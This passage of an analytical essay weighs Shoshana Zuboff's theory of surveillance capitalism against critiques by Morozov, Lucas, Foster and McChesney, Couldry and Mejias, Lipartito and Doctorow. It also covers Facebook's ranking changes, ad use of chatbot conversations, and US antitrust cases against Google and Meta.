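Facebook's change to its News Feed in 2018 is Zuboff's chief example of the cycle. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen made public in 2021 showed another reason: executives were alarmed that comments and other signs of engagement had fallen through 2017. The new ranking gave more points to posts that drew comments and emotional reactions. By the summer of 2018, some of the declines had slowed or reversed, but users said in Facebook's surveys that the feed was making them feel worse.

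### Shannon's theory and radical indifference

To explain why such a system lets falsehood through, Zuboff goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon wanted to know how to send a message accurately. He set meaning aside because a telephone line has to carry whatever people choose to say, so an engineer can't design it around one conversation. The "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", he wrote, and what counts is that the sender picks one message from a set of possible ones.

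This makes it possible to measure information in bits. Picking one out of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. With 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, each character takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. The sentence "the bridge is closed" has 20 characters, so it takes about 95 bits. Twenty random characters also take about 95 bits, and the sentence takes the same number whether or not it is true.

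Zuboff argues that Facebook has carried this "blindness by design" over from machines to people. Meaning is irrelevant to a surveillance capitalist's business, just as it was to Shannon's engineering problem. Clicks on lies and clicks on corrections both help predict what the user will do next, and checking every post for truth would slow the flow of data the company depends on. This is her economic explanation of radical indifference, which here extends from what people believe to whether what they read is true, harmful or kind. She says the result is epistemic chaos, in which corrupt information spreads so widely that nobody can control it.

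Zuboff's comparison with Shannon's theory fits Facebook's data well but its feed badly. Shannon's system delivers every message it receives, while a feed picks a few posts out of thousands and leaves the rest unseen, which is nearly the opposite of treating all messages alike. Every digital service also depends on Shannon's theory, including online encyclopaedias and hospital records, and not all of them have become chaotic. Facebook's feed differs because of its rule for ranking posts, which people at Facebook created.

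As evidence that the chaos is real, Zuboff cites an estimate that Americans read fake news stories 760 million times before the 2016 election. That is about three stories for each adult over a long campaign, which seems too few to count as chaos. She also points out that the share of the world's people living under autocracy rose from 48% to 68% between 2010 and 2020, as Facebook spread, and names disinformation on social media as a key mechanism. But most of that rise comes from India, which has nearly a fifth of the world's population and which the researchers who compile the figure had reclassified as an autocracy. India's politics had many causes besides Facebook. The section "How far ranked feeds change what people see and believe" covers studies of how much false content people see and how it affects them.

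### The two Facebook memos

Zuboff supports the charge of indifference with two internal documents. Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive, wrote the older one, which leaked in 2018. He wrote that connecting people might help someone find love but might also get someone killed in a terrorist attack. He argued that anything that let Facebook connect more people more often was still "*de facto* good", and that this justified the company's methods of growth. After the leak, Bosworth said he had written the memo to provoke debate and had never agreed with it, and Zuckerberg also rejected it.

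Even taken at face value, the memo is about growth. Bosworth doesn't discuss how Facebook should rank posts or whether posts are true. He shows a kind of indifference by putting growth above its consequences, but he is aware of them, since he describes them in detail.

The other document dates from 2021. In it, privacy engineers in Facebook's advertising division warned that the company couldn't safely promise not to use certain data for certain purposes, as new laws would require, because it lacked an "adequate level of control and explainability" over its own systems. The models that chose ads used 15,000 features, and one of these, which recorded whether a user had moved to a new city, depended on about 6,000 tables of data. The engineers compared the data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, which nobody could put back in the bottle or keep to the permitted parts of the lake.

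This memo is strong evidence for Zuboff's claims about data. If Facebook's own engineers couldn't tell where a piece of personal information went, a user who agreed to one use of it couldn't be sure it wasn't used in other ways, and a regulator had little chance of checking. That would also be a reason to limit what companies collect rather than how they use it.

Zuboff also takes what Facebook's engineers wrote as confirmation that the company cannot tell truth from lies. They wrote that its systems would need some "semantic awareness" of their data, a phrase that recalls Shannon. But they meant that the systems should identify what kind of data they were handling, such as a home address or a purchase, and what the rules allowed them to do with it. This is a separate problem from detecting false stories, and a company could solve either one without solving the other.

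### Whether platforms are blind to meaning

Zuboff writes that these systems can't decipher what they transmit. This is wrong as a description of how platforms work, because they use software to find nudity, threats and terrorist propaganda, and send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Zuboff reports in her own paper that Facebook internally tracked trends in violence and incitement, labeled Trump's false claims, and reduced the reach of groups that repeatedly shared misinformation. A system that treats all messages as equivalent couldn't do any of this.

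Zuboff calls platforms' efforts to curb misinformation theatre. A team of French researchers found that when Facebook demoted groups that repeatedly shared misinformation, individual posts got less engagement but the groups' total engagement did not fall. Checking whether a post is true is also harder than identifying its subject. Software can easily recognise that a post is about vaccines, but the post's accuracy may depend on a study published last week.

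Facebook's decisions after 2018 are better explained by a reluctance to lose engagement than by blindness. In April 2019 a data scientist there proposed a way to limit posts that people had reshared many times over, which tended to be negative and sensational. Tests on political and health information had shown that it worked. Zuckerberg held back, concerned that it would also reduce "positive" engagement, and other proposals failed for similar reasons. In these cases Facebook could tell which posts were likely to do harm and knew how to reduce them, but was unwilling to accept the loss of engagement. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led its work on elections and civic life, warned against "treating all engagement equally, irrespective of content", which implies that the company could have treated it differently.

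Much of Zuboff's argument survives if radical indifference describes what platform owners want rather than what their machines can understand. That account of owners is plausible, at least when truth and engagement conflict. But it also makes the problem look less hopeless than she believes. She argues that rules can't fix a system incapable of following them, and so defends abolishing large-scale data extraction altogether. If the failure lies mainly in what owners choose to reward, then laws or different owners could change it.

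### How indifferent owners can spread values

Zuboff also accuses the platforms of shaping what people come to value, though an owner who doesn't care what anyone posts seems unlikely to do that.

One answer is that a ranking rule can favour certain content even if nobody prefers it. Suppose 10% of the posts on a platform are insulting, and each gets three times as much engagement as an ordinary post. If the platform showed every post equally often, the insulting ones would receive 25% of all engagement (0.3 out of 1.2). A platform that ranks by engagement will show them more often, which raises their share further, even if the owner has no opinion about insults. This also resolves an apparent contradiction in Zuboff's paper, which describes platforms as indifferent to the truth but corrupt information as "good for business". Platforms benefit from whatever tends to accompany falsehood, such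 as novelty or outrage, rather than from falsehood itself.

People who want an audience then learn what kinds of posts rank highly. After the 2018 change, political parties in Poland and elsewhere in Europe told Facebook that they had begun to publish far more negative posts, because positive posts and discussions of policy no longer reached anyone. A formula that ranks conflict highly can thus lead a party's press office, and perhaps its voters, to favour conflict too. The evidence here is the parties' own account, not a measurement, and they had an interest in blaming Facebook for their behaviour. But they were well placed to know how their own posts had changed.

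Indifference to content might explain why a platform encourages anger in general, since it favours whatever a given audience reacts to, but it can't explain why a platform would promote one party's anger over another's. Zuboff's own account includes executives who were far from indifferent. Facebook's leaders feared that Republican politicians would retaliate if the company restricted misinformation, much of which came from the right, and she says this fear helped to stop or weaken several proposals. They were responding to who would benefit from the content, as well as to how much engagement it drew. An owner who promotes his own opinions fits the theory even less, and "Whether owners steer content deliberately" examines the evidence for that.

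### Artificial intelligence

In *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*, an *El País* interview published on 15 December, Zuboff told Nagovitch (2025) that "AI is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand." The claim follows from her second stage, in which the companies with the most data and computing power take control of producing knowledge.

The next day, 16 December, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, as it had announced in October. Someone who chats with the assistant about hiking may later see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target ads, and it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea at first. The conversations fit Zuboff's definition of behavioural surplus almost exactly, and they may be unusually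 revealing, since people explain their plans and worries to a chatbot in full sentences.

OpenAI's move into advertising fits her account less neatly. In January 2026 the company said it would test ads in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It said that ads would be separate from the answers and would not influence them, and that advertisers would not see the conversations. An ad chosen from the subject of the current conversation works much like the search ad for a plumber in the first section, which is chosen mostly from the request itself. The business is closer to Zuboff's model if the company also uses past conversations to choose ads, or begins to adjust the answers to please advertisers.

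Other AI income depends little on predicting anyone's behaviour, since subscribers pay a monthly fee and businesses pay for the computing they use. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of text and images without asking most of the people who made them, which resembles the taking that Zuboff objects to in Google's early history. But they can charge for the answers these models give without forecasting what a particular person will buy. Her economic argument about prediction therefore applies to the part of AI that advertising pays for, though her moral argument about taking applies more broadly.

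Zuboff's question of who decides matters more with chatbots than with search engines, because a chatbot often gives one answer instead of a page of links to choose from. Her idea of blindness by design describes a chatbot even less well than it describes a feed, because the company trains the model to respond to the meaning of a question and decides which answers it should refuse to give.

By the summer of 2026, Zuboff's language had hardened. In *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, an essay for *El País*, Zuboff (2026) calls the leaders of the big technology companies "totalitarians-for-profit" and holds a group of corporate power brokers responsible for democratic collapse around the world. In 2022 she had called the outcome an "accidental dystopia" that arose because democracies failed to make laws for the internet. She had also insisted that instrumentarian power was different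 from totalitarianism, which needs its subjects to believe. "For-profit" may be meant to keep that distinction by describing people who seek total control for money rather than for a doctrine. If she now thinks that these leaders do want the public to believe particular things, she would have to give up the concept of radical indifference or limit it to the owners it still fits.

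## The objection that the theory misreads capitalism

Zuboff takes much of her vocabulary, including "surplus", "dispossession" and "accumulation", from Marxist economics, and some of her sharpest critics work in or near that tradition. They mostly agree with her that Google and Facebook have too much power, but they think the system she describes as new is an old one.

### Morozov on profit and data

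In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review for *The Baffler*, Morozov (2019) starts from Zuboff's earlier hopes. In *The Support Economy* (2002), she and James Maxmin predicted a "distributed capitalism" in which firms would prosper by serving each customer as an individual. As late as 2009, she was praising Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted on their own terms. Google then grew rich from advertising, and Zuboff came to see surveillance capitalism as a wrong turn away from the distributed capitalism she had predicted.

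Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born writer on technology and politics, thinks this background shaped her method. Alfred Chandler, a business historian at Harvard, had explained the giant American corporation as a successful adaptation to new technology. His critics replied that the corporations pursued profit and power, and that efficiency was sometimes a by-product. Morozov argues that Zuboff explains Google much as Chandler explained General Motors, by claiming that each era has its imperatives and that the firms that obey them succeed.

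Morozov argues that Zuboff assumes what she needs to prove. Nobody disputes that Google and Facebook collect data and that some of their uses of it harm people. But Zuboff also claims that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism and that its need for data now outranks the older need for profit. To establish this, she would have to compare her explanation with others, which Morozov says she never does. In place of evidence, he finds the circular claim that surveillance capitalists extract data because surveillance capitalism demands it.

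Morozov's own explanation is simpler. Technology companies, like all companies, want to stay profitable over the long run. They try to outgrow their rivals, push costs onto other people and use political influence, and they collect data or shape behaviour when that helps. Amazon uses data from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books and to sell advertising. Zuboff's scheme places the Kindle in two kinds of capitalism at once, while Morozov's treats Amazon as a company seeking sales. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors such as SoftBank kept funding its growth in the hope that it would defeat its competitors, and its data was at most a means to that end.

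This criticism is strong against Zuboff's claims about a whole age but weaker against her account of particular firms. Nearly all companies want profit, so that motive can't explain why Google kept and used its search logs when General Motors in 1965 did not track its drivers. Zuboff offers a reason specific to sellers of predictions, who gain from more data, then from more varied data, then from intervening in people's behavior. That argument could be wrong, but it isn't circular. She also accepts that these companies still compete and seek profits. Chris Hables Gray (2019), in *The threat of surveillance capitalism*, compared her account with Morozov's and several others and found hers convincing.

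The two theories differ over what companies will do when another business is more profitable than behavioural data. If profit is the basic motive, they will move to that business. Morozov wrote in 2019 that the main digital business might shift from personalised advertising to cloud computing or artificial intelligence, which would be consistent with his theory. Alphabet's cloud business has since grown much faster than its advertising. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, charging subscribers first and testing advertisements later, but this also looks like a company trying whatever will make money. Events since 2019 favour Morozov's view that the profit motive governs the pursuit of behavioural data.

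Morozov also objects to what Zuboff leaves out. Google's value comes partly from its engineers and from the websites whose pages it indexes without paying them. Her focus on users makes these relationships look unimportant. He asks why anyone should worry more about Alexa listening to customers than about how Amazon treats its warehouse workers. Zuboff could fairly answer that a book about one harm need not rank all the others, and that her first book was about workers. But because she claims to describe the dominant form of capitalism, she needs to account for more than one harm.

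Morozov wants social rights, including a right to an internet built on cooperation, in place of Zuboff's programme of individual rights. He also faults her for ignoring proposals for more equal forms of data ownership. Zuboff thinks "data ownership" accepts the original taking of the data, and that people who owned what they gave Facebook would still have no control over the predictions Facebook made from it. This is a sound objection to a scheme in which each person owns a private file, but not to common ownership, under which the public could claim the predictions as well.

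### Whether data can be stolen

Rob Lucas examines Zuboff's economic concepts more carefully in *The Surveillance Business* (2020). He thinks the phrase "surveillance capitalism" refers to something real, but argues that most of the economics Zuboff attaches to it fails.

Lucas first rejects the charge of theft. Copying a person's search history, unlike stealing her bicycle, leaves her with everything she had before. Data also only describes what people do. If a neighbour writes down when a woman leaves her house, he has not taken her comings and goings, and the notes were never her property. Lucas concludes that talk of expropriation confuses behaviour with the record of it.

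Copying someone's information can still leave them worse off. Suppose a woman would pay up to $100 for a coat, and a shop that doesn't know this charges $70. She comes out $30 ahead. If the shop buys data that reveals her limit, it can charge her $99, and her gain falls to $1. She still has the information, but she loses $29 because the shop now has it too.

Zuboff's better answer is that people are wronged by losing the power to decide. *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (Zuboff, 2018) defines extraction as the relations and infrastructure with which a firm "asserts authority" over its raw material. One party can take authority over something from another even when the thing itself can be copied endlessly. Costeja González, the Spanish lawyer in the right-to-be-forgotten case, had lost any say in whether strangers would read about his old debts, although Google had taken no object from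 him. Likewise, a doctor who entertains dinner guests with a patient's medical history has stolen nothing, but few people would think that makes it acceptable.

This answer seems right to me to the extent that it explains the wrong, but it costs Zuboff something.

People learn things about one another all the time without asking, so Zuboff needs to explain which observations require permission. If the wrong lies in taking away people's decision about what others may know about them, real consent should fix it. Yet she has compared bargaining over online advertising to bargaining over a child's hours in a factory, which implies that people should not be able to sell some decisions. That claim needs a further argument. The loss of a decision also doesn't explain how companies get rich, even if it explains why people are wronged, whereas the enclosure of common land both wronged people and enriched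 the landlord, who ended up with the land.

Keith Breckenridge (2020) reads Zuboff's language of dispossession as "fighting talk", chosen to revive the regulation of surveillance in liberal democracies. That language may well succeed politically, but in economic terms the word "theft" adds little to the claim about authority and invites an objection that the claim alone can withstand.

### What the surplus is left over from

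Lucas next asks what behavioural surplus is surplus to. A surplus is normally what is left after a need is met, but data doesn't run out when a company uses it. The same click can improve a search engine and help choose an advertisement, so Lucas sees two uses of the same data rather than the two portions Zuboff describes.

Suppose a search engine records 100 kinds of fact about its users, using 60 only to improve search, 10 only to choose advertisements, and 30 for both. Zuboff defines the surplus by use, so it includes the 40 kinds used for advertising. If the surplus were instead defined as what the company could do without and still run and improve its search engine, it would include only 10. Her claim that advertising revenue comes from the surplus depends on the broader definition, but her claim that companies take more than the service requires is true only of the 10 kinds used solely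 for advertising. If a law banned using data for advertising, the company would still have a reason to collect the other 90.

Lucas adds China's social credit system, which punishes and rewards citizens for their conduct. Zuboff treats it as drawing on behavioural surplus, though its purpose is social control rather than sales. If data must be used commercially to count as surplus, the system's data shouldn't qualify, but if use for control is enough, it is hard to say which government records wouldn't.

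A defender can point to a passage of Zuboff's book, reproduced by e-flux, in which the data not applied to improving the service "are declared as a proprietary behavioural surplus". On this reading, data become surplus when a company claims the right to use them for its own ends. This is coherent, and European data protection law similarly ties data to the purposes for which a company collected them. The line between surplus and data that improve the service is also easy to draw in some cases. For example, Meta's code on a shop's checkout page doesn't help users see their friends' photographs.

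But a company can't run short of a status, so treating surplus as a status doesn't explain why companies keep collecting more data. They do so because more data makes for better predictions, which is explanation enough without the word "surplus". Facebook's engineers, who compared the company's data to ink poured into a lake, could not have said how much of it was surplus.

### Advertising as a cost to other firms

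Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism the dominant form of capitalism. Lucas replies that its leading companies live mainly on advertising, which other companies pay for out of their own income. If two pizzerias in a small town each spend $1,000 a month on Facebook advertisements to keep customers from going to the other, the town eats as much pizza as before, but $2,000 a month moves from the pizzerias to Facebook. Classical economists called such expenses the *faux frais* (incidental costs) of production. However clever the advertising becomes, its sellers can't earn more than their customers are able to pay, which limits how far they can drive the rest of the economy.

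New Socialist's *Resisting Surveillance Capitalism* replies on Zuboff's behalf that advertising is not essential to her theory. Predictions about behaviour can also help mobilise voters or keep them at home, bring visitors to a particular place, or serve a government's policies. This is a fair account of the theory, and Zuboff's examples from insurance and carmaking support it. The facts give her less support. Lucas notes that advertising is still the usual reason private companies hoard data about users, even in "smart" cities and connected devices. Ford's plan to earn money from its drivers' data was a hope expressed by its chief executive.

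The pizzeria example also doesn't settle the matter among Marxists. One school holds that rich economies suffer from too little demand, so advertising that persuades people to spend more can keep the whole system going. On that view, one firm's advertising costs may lead to sales for another. Lucas's argument is strongest where advertising only moves customers between firms.

Even there, the argument is about economic weight. A business can be a minor cost to the firms that pay for it and still have a major influence on what the public reads. Newspapers, for example, were never a large part of any economy, but their owners could make trouble for a government.

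### Certainty and finite incomes

Zuboff says that surveillance capitalists pursue total certainty about what people will do. Lucas answers that they could never sell it to everyone, because customers have limited money and each certain purchase makes others less likely. If a household has $100 to spend, a platform can't guarantee three advertisers a $50 sale each. Lucas thinks it makes more sense for platforms to predict just well enough that several companies will pay to chase the same customers, and that anything beyond that would be "throwing money in a hole".

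He is right that certainty for everyone is impossible, but a platform can still gain a lot by getting closer to it. Suppose a household will buy one sofa from one of three shops, and each shop would make $200 on the sale. With an ordinary advertisement, the shop that buys the ad space has a half chance of winning the customer, and each of the others has a quarter. The space is then worth $50 to a shop, because having it rather than losing it to a rival raises the shop's chance of a $200 profit by a quarter. If the platform could decide the household's choice, only the shop that bought the space would make the sale, so the space would be worth the full $200. The household buys one sofa either way, but the platform can charge up to four times as much.

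Finite incomes therefore limit the value of control to roughly the profit the sellers would have made. Platforms still have an incentive to move towards that limit, and Zuboff's argument depends only on this incentive, so she can drop the exaggerated phrase "total certainty". Near the limit, the shops would be handing over almost all their profit and would be looking hard for another way to reach customers. Whether they could find one depends on how much competition the platform has.

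Lucas suggests that attention economics, which treats people's attention as the scarce good that companies compete for, would describe the business better. He is also less worried than Zuboff about Facebook persuading people to buy things, since they are at least formally free to refuse. He thinks unequal knowledge becomes dangerous when people can't refuse, as when somebody pays to manipulate an election, the authorities track protesters, or a hidden score determines who gets a chance in life. Many of these cases involve the state, and he complains that Zuboff treats it as passive, apart from some bad laws. In the 1970s the American company TRW, which had close ties to the CIA, was already gathering data on tens of millions of consumers to sell to lenders. Zuboff's 2022 paper partly answers this complaint by giving the intelligence agencies a larger role.

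### Foster and McChesney on monopoly and war

The state was central to the first theory called "surveillance capitalism," by John Bellamy Foster and Robert McChesney. They built on the work of Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, American Marxists who argued in the 1960s that large corporations with little price competition earn more than they can profitably invest. Baran and Sweezy called this excess "surplus," a word Zuboff uses for data, but they meant money and productive capacity. They argued that the economy stagnates if nothing absorbs this surplus.

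Military spending absorbed the economic surplus during the Second World War. Foster and McChesney note that American output rose by 65% between 1940 and 1944, and industrial production by 90%, as the government kept ordering arms. In their account, permanent military spending and a huge marketing industry absorbed the surplus after the war, and the growth of finance later helped. The military needs information about enemies, marketers about customers, and lenders about borrowers. Surveillance developed in all three fields, and the internet connected them.

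In *The Internet and Monopoly Capitalism*, a review of McChesney's work, Auerbach and Clark similarly argue that public money, often military, paid for the research behind the internet, and that private companies turned much of its potential for public wealth into private riches. They treat the decline of journalism as part of the same process, so the theory of monopoly capitalism can explain the poor state of public information without relying on Facebook's news feed.

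As a remedy, Foster and McChesney want the digital revolution "demilitarized and subjected to democratic values and governance", which they expect to require the end of American empire. They explain better than Zuboff does why spies, lenders and advertisers developed such similar tools, but they are less able to explain why Google changed its advertising when it did or why platforms rank posts differently, because a shortage of outlets for investment is much too general a cause.

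Zuboff has a political reason to resist such a broad theory. She insists that particular people created surveillance capitalism, so it is open to democratic contest and "may even be outlawed". If it follows from monopoly capitalism itself, a law against it would leave the underlying cause in place. That is a reason to hope Foster and McChesney are wrong, but it isn't evidence against their theory.

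### Data colonialism

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now treat human life as European empires treated land, metals and labour, as something free to take. They compare online terms of service to the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud, in Spanish, to people who could not understand it, before seizing their land. Colonial wealth helped to pay for the industrial capitalism that followed, and Couldry and Mejias think the taking of data may likewise be helping to create a form of capitalism that doesn't exist yet.

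Couldry and Mejias's theory covers more than Zuboff's. It applies to employers who track their staff and to Chinese as well as American companies, and it does not depend on a behavioural surplus or a market in predictions. Zuboff also uses colonial comparisons, and Breckenridge notes that she writes of today's equivalent of the "dark continents". But Couldry and Mejias treat conquest as the explanation, whereas Zuboff uses it as one image among several.

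An obvious objection is that colonialism killed and enslaved people on a vast scale, and using Facebook is nothing like that. Couldry and Mejias answer that they are comparing the historical role of appropriation, not the violence. Lucas's point about copying is harder for them to answer. People driven off their land could no longer farm it, so many had to work for whoever had taken it, but someone whose movements a phone company records can still move about as before. Couldry and Mejias could also give the reply about lost authority, but it makes data less like land.

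This objection draws on an old dispute over whether capitalism still depends on seizing things. Morozov describes two camps in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*. Robert Brenner and his followers hold that capitalists get their surplus by employing people who must work to live, and that conquest and plunder are not part of capitalism itself. Immanuel Wallerstein held that rich countries have gone on taking resources from poor ones throughout capitalism's history. Morozov finds Wallerstein's account messier but more convincing. If Wallerstein is correct, Zuboff may be right that companies take what isn't theirs but wrong that this makes them a new kind of capitalist.

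### Surveillance before computers

Historians make the charge of false novelty in more detail. Kenneth Lipartito (2021), in *The Broken Icon of Shoshana Zuboff*, points out that employers have monitored workers, both enslaved and free, for centuries. Americans were denouncing credit reporting as spying by the mid-nineteenth century. Marketing departments have studied customers and used the results in advertising for more than a hundred years, and after the Second World War companies tested office workers to see whether they would fit in. The word "surveillance" dates from around the French Revolution, when states that had turned their subjects into citizens began keeping track of who they were.

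Lipartito doesn't condemn all this surveillance, because most people in a modern society are strangers to one another, and a lender who knows nothing about a stranger will probably not lend to him. He proposes exploring a "middle landscape" between Zuboff's early hopes and her later despair, in which institutions still gather information about people but have to be open in return. He offers Scandinavia as a possible example, but acknowledges that people there may accept being known because they already trusted their institutions.

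He also makes good use of *The Support Economy*, in which Zuboff and Maxmin imagine a family, the Aceros, whose personal adviser, David, pays their bills and rebooks their cancelled flights. To do this for everyone, Zuboff and Maxmin wanted a digital platform that would capture all of a person's relevant transactions. Zuboff's ideal therefore relied on much the same technology as the surveillance capitalism she later warned against.

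Zuboff's answer is in the opening pages of her 2019 book, which describe the Aware Home, a project developed by Georgia Tech engineers in 2000. The home was full of sensors, but its residents owned the data and decided what happened to it. Zuboff is concerned with who controls data and who benefits from it, not with its collection as such. This position is consistent with the argument about lost decisions, but it makes "surveillance" an awkward word for her title.

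The historians are right that the motives and many of the methods are old, and Zuboff should stop calling the whole "unprecedented." A better reply on novelty is that the combination of continuous observation of individuals with automatic experiments on what they see is more recent. A Victorian credit agency could tell a lender whether a merchant paid his debts, but it could not rearrange what the merchant read every morning, try several arrangements on a million other merchants, and keep the one that made them borrow most. Marketing departments would have liked to do this but lacked the means. An old practice can also still be objectionable, as those nineteenth-century complaints about credit reporting suggest.

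### Control of information without a surplus

Most of Zuboff's argument about public knowledge doesn't depend on the existence of a behavioural surplus. Epistemic inequality is equally large whether the data was left over, stolen or freely given. Her questions about who knows and who decides concern authority, and Lucas's arguments don't affect them.

Zuboff's argument about the cycle of engagement also survives this objection, because a platform has the same incentive to hold people's attention whether or not their data also improves the service. Felix Stalder (2019) proposes a replacement for surplus that fits this argument well. Zuboff adds human experience to Polanyi's list of fictitious commodities, while Stalder would add engagement, the form in which companies sell ordinary communication. Laws and professional standards once partly separated conversation from its sale, and in his view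 the platforms ended that separation. Stalder's proposal therefore locates the harm in what happens to conversation rather than to the records, as a theory of public information requires.

The objection weakens Zuboff's reason for attacking data collection first. She treats disinformation as a result of extraction, but if there is no surplus, data is only one of several inputs to a business that sells attention. A platform forbidden to collect most of that data would still profit from whatever kept people looking. Zuboff herself describes information spaces that a few companies control, and they would keep that control after a ban on extraction as long as people had nowhere else to go.

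## The objection that monopoly is the real source of power

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks most of the problem is that people have no alternative to the big technology companies. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he agrees with Zuboff that these companies are dangerous and that being watched changes people for the worse. But he thinks the companies owe their power to governments that let them buy or squeeze out their rivals, and that mass surveillance is one result of that power rather than its source.

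### The sales pitch

Critics of Google and Facebook usually assume that whatever the companies say about themselves is false. Doctorow complains that Zuboff makes an exception for their claims to advertisers, the people they have most reason to exaggerate to. Large ad sales don't prove those claims, since advertisers may share a delusion or have no other way to reach their customers.

This objection damages some of Zuboff's evidence more than the rest. Facebook's 2017 document about anxious young Australians was a pitch, but its engineers were not selling anything when they admitted that they had lost track of the company's data. Doctorow's doubt is about whether the companies can persuade people, and he offers no measurements of his own. ("How far targeted messages change behaviour" covers the experiments.)

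He also has a different explanation for what Zuboff calls epistemic chaos. The arguments for a flat Earth are no better than they were a generation ago, and the evidence against them is easier to find, so he doubts that clever persuasion made the idea popular. He suspects that people who have lived through real conspiracies, in which companies and officials buried inconvenient facts, find invented ones easier to believe. On this view, platforms still do harm by helping believers find one another. But corruption is old, so it can't explain a recent change unless it has grown worse or become more visible.

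### Four kinds of persuasion

Doctorow divides persuasion into four kinds, and only the last resembles the control that Zuboff fears.

*Segmenting* means finding people who already want something, as when a company advertises nappies near a maternity ward. Platforms can do this far more precisely using what people read and buy. Doctorow calls it "seriously creepy" but doesn't think it takes away anyone's free will. A politician may start a movement by bringing together voters who secretly agree with her, but she hasn't changed their minds.

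*Deception* usually works because the victim doesn't know better. When Doctorow's daughter caught head lice, a daycare worker told him that olive oil would get rid of them, and he believed it until he tried it. Behavioural data help a swindler find people who are desperate for a loan, but the lie itself doesn't depend on the data.

*Domination* means controlling what people find when they look for information.

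*Bypassing reason* includes countdown timers on checkout pages and games that give rewards at unpredictable moments. Doctorow accepts that these tricks can work very well for a while and that a few people never become immune to them. But most people get used to them, especially once every company has copied them. Zynga, which made the game *FarmVille*, lost half its users within two years of its peak.

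| Kind of persuasion | Need for behavioural data | Need for market dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Segmenting | High, beyond obvious places such as maternity wards | None |
| Deception | Low, though data help to find victims | Low, though a high search ranking helps |
| Domination | None | Total |
| Bypassing reason | Often low, since a countdown timer works on strangers | None |

Doctorow adds that campaigns often combine several kinds, and that more data can help at each step.

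Doctorow's point that people get used to tricks also gives him another explanation of why companies collect so much data. Zuboff infers from the scale of collection that data must be extremely valuable. Doctorow suggests that each technique wears off so quickly that companies must keep collecting data just to remain as effective as they are. Both theories predict that collection will grow, so its growth doesn't favour either.

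He also argues that a tiny response rate is still tiny after it triples. He is right that this gives a platform little power over any one person. But even a small rise in purchases makes ad space worth more, as in the countdown clock example, so Zuboff is right that the platform has a strong incentive to use what power it has.

### How a platform becomes hard to leave

A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people join. Suppose a woman has 50 friends on a social network and values contact with each at $1 a month. A rival opens with a better design, worth an extra $20 a month to her. If all her friends moved with her, she would be $20 better off, but if she moved alone, she would gain $20 and lose $50. Moving makes her better off only after at least 16 friends have moved (20 + 16 is more than 50 − 16). Her friends face the same calculation, so they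 may all stay on the old network even though they would be better off if everyone moved.

Switching costs, such as losing old photographs or learning a new system, make leaving even harder. If leaving costs her the equivalent of $10 a month, she will wait until 21 friends have moved. People are less locked in when they can use both services at once, as many do.

Search engines have a different kind of network effect. Few people care which search engine their friends use, but Google learns from everyone's clicks which results are useful, and a new rival has few clicks to learn from. Behavioural data contribute to Google's dominance in search, so Doctorow's diagnosis overlaps with Zuboff's.

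A dominant company can also buy services that might replace it. Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Google made more than 260 acquisitions between 2001 and 2020, according to a congressional count cited in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026). Its purchases included YouTube and the phone operating system Android, which brought Google new data as well as new markets.

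Finally, a company can pay to be the default. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Users can change this setting, but the payment makes sense only if many of them don't. A better search engine might therefore fail because too few people try it.

### Controlling information without persuading anyone

Doctorow wrote in 2020 that Google handled more than 86% of web searches. He imagines fraudsters who want people to think the Brooklyn Bridge is 5,800 feet long, when it is 5,989. If Google ranks their pages first, most people who look up the length will get it wrong. If 86,000 out of 100,000 searchers use Google and half of those accept the first answer, Google will give 43,000 people a false belief without knowing anything about them or overcoming any resistance.

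Anyone who doubts the figure will probably check it on Google too, so Google controls access to both the claim and the rebuttal. In Zuboff's terms, it decides who knows, and it could do so even if it deleted every user's history. If there were several search engines of similar size, the fraudsters would have to fool several ranking systems, and a suspicious reader could compare the results.

Doctorow concludes that dominance has "massive, enduring effects", while campaigns to replace true beliefs with false ones have small, temporary effects. The comparison is a little unfair, because part of the difference comes from how firmly people hold the belief. Few people have an opinion about the length of a bridge, so a dominant search engine could easily mislead them about it, but it would also struggle to talk a doctor out of believing in vaccines. Still, people mostly use search engines to look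 up things they don't yet know, which is where control over the results matters most.

### What the courts have found

American courts have ruled on whether Google and Meta are monopolies in three large cases.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024: Google illegally maintained a monopoly | September 2025: no forced sale of the Chrome browser and no ban on default payments | Both sides have appealed |
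| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025: Google held illegal monopolies | September 2026: no forced sales, but six years of rules on treating rivals fairly | In September the government left open an appeal |
| FTC v. Meta | December 2020 | November 2025: Meta has no monopoly now | None | The government has appealed |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google broke the law by paying Apple, Samsung, Verizon and others for exclusive default placement. He did not fault it for building a better search engine, which is how it first won the market. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let the payments continue, partly because he thought AI companies now threatened Google's position. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals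 court to reverse the decision on payments. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. The two sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

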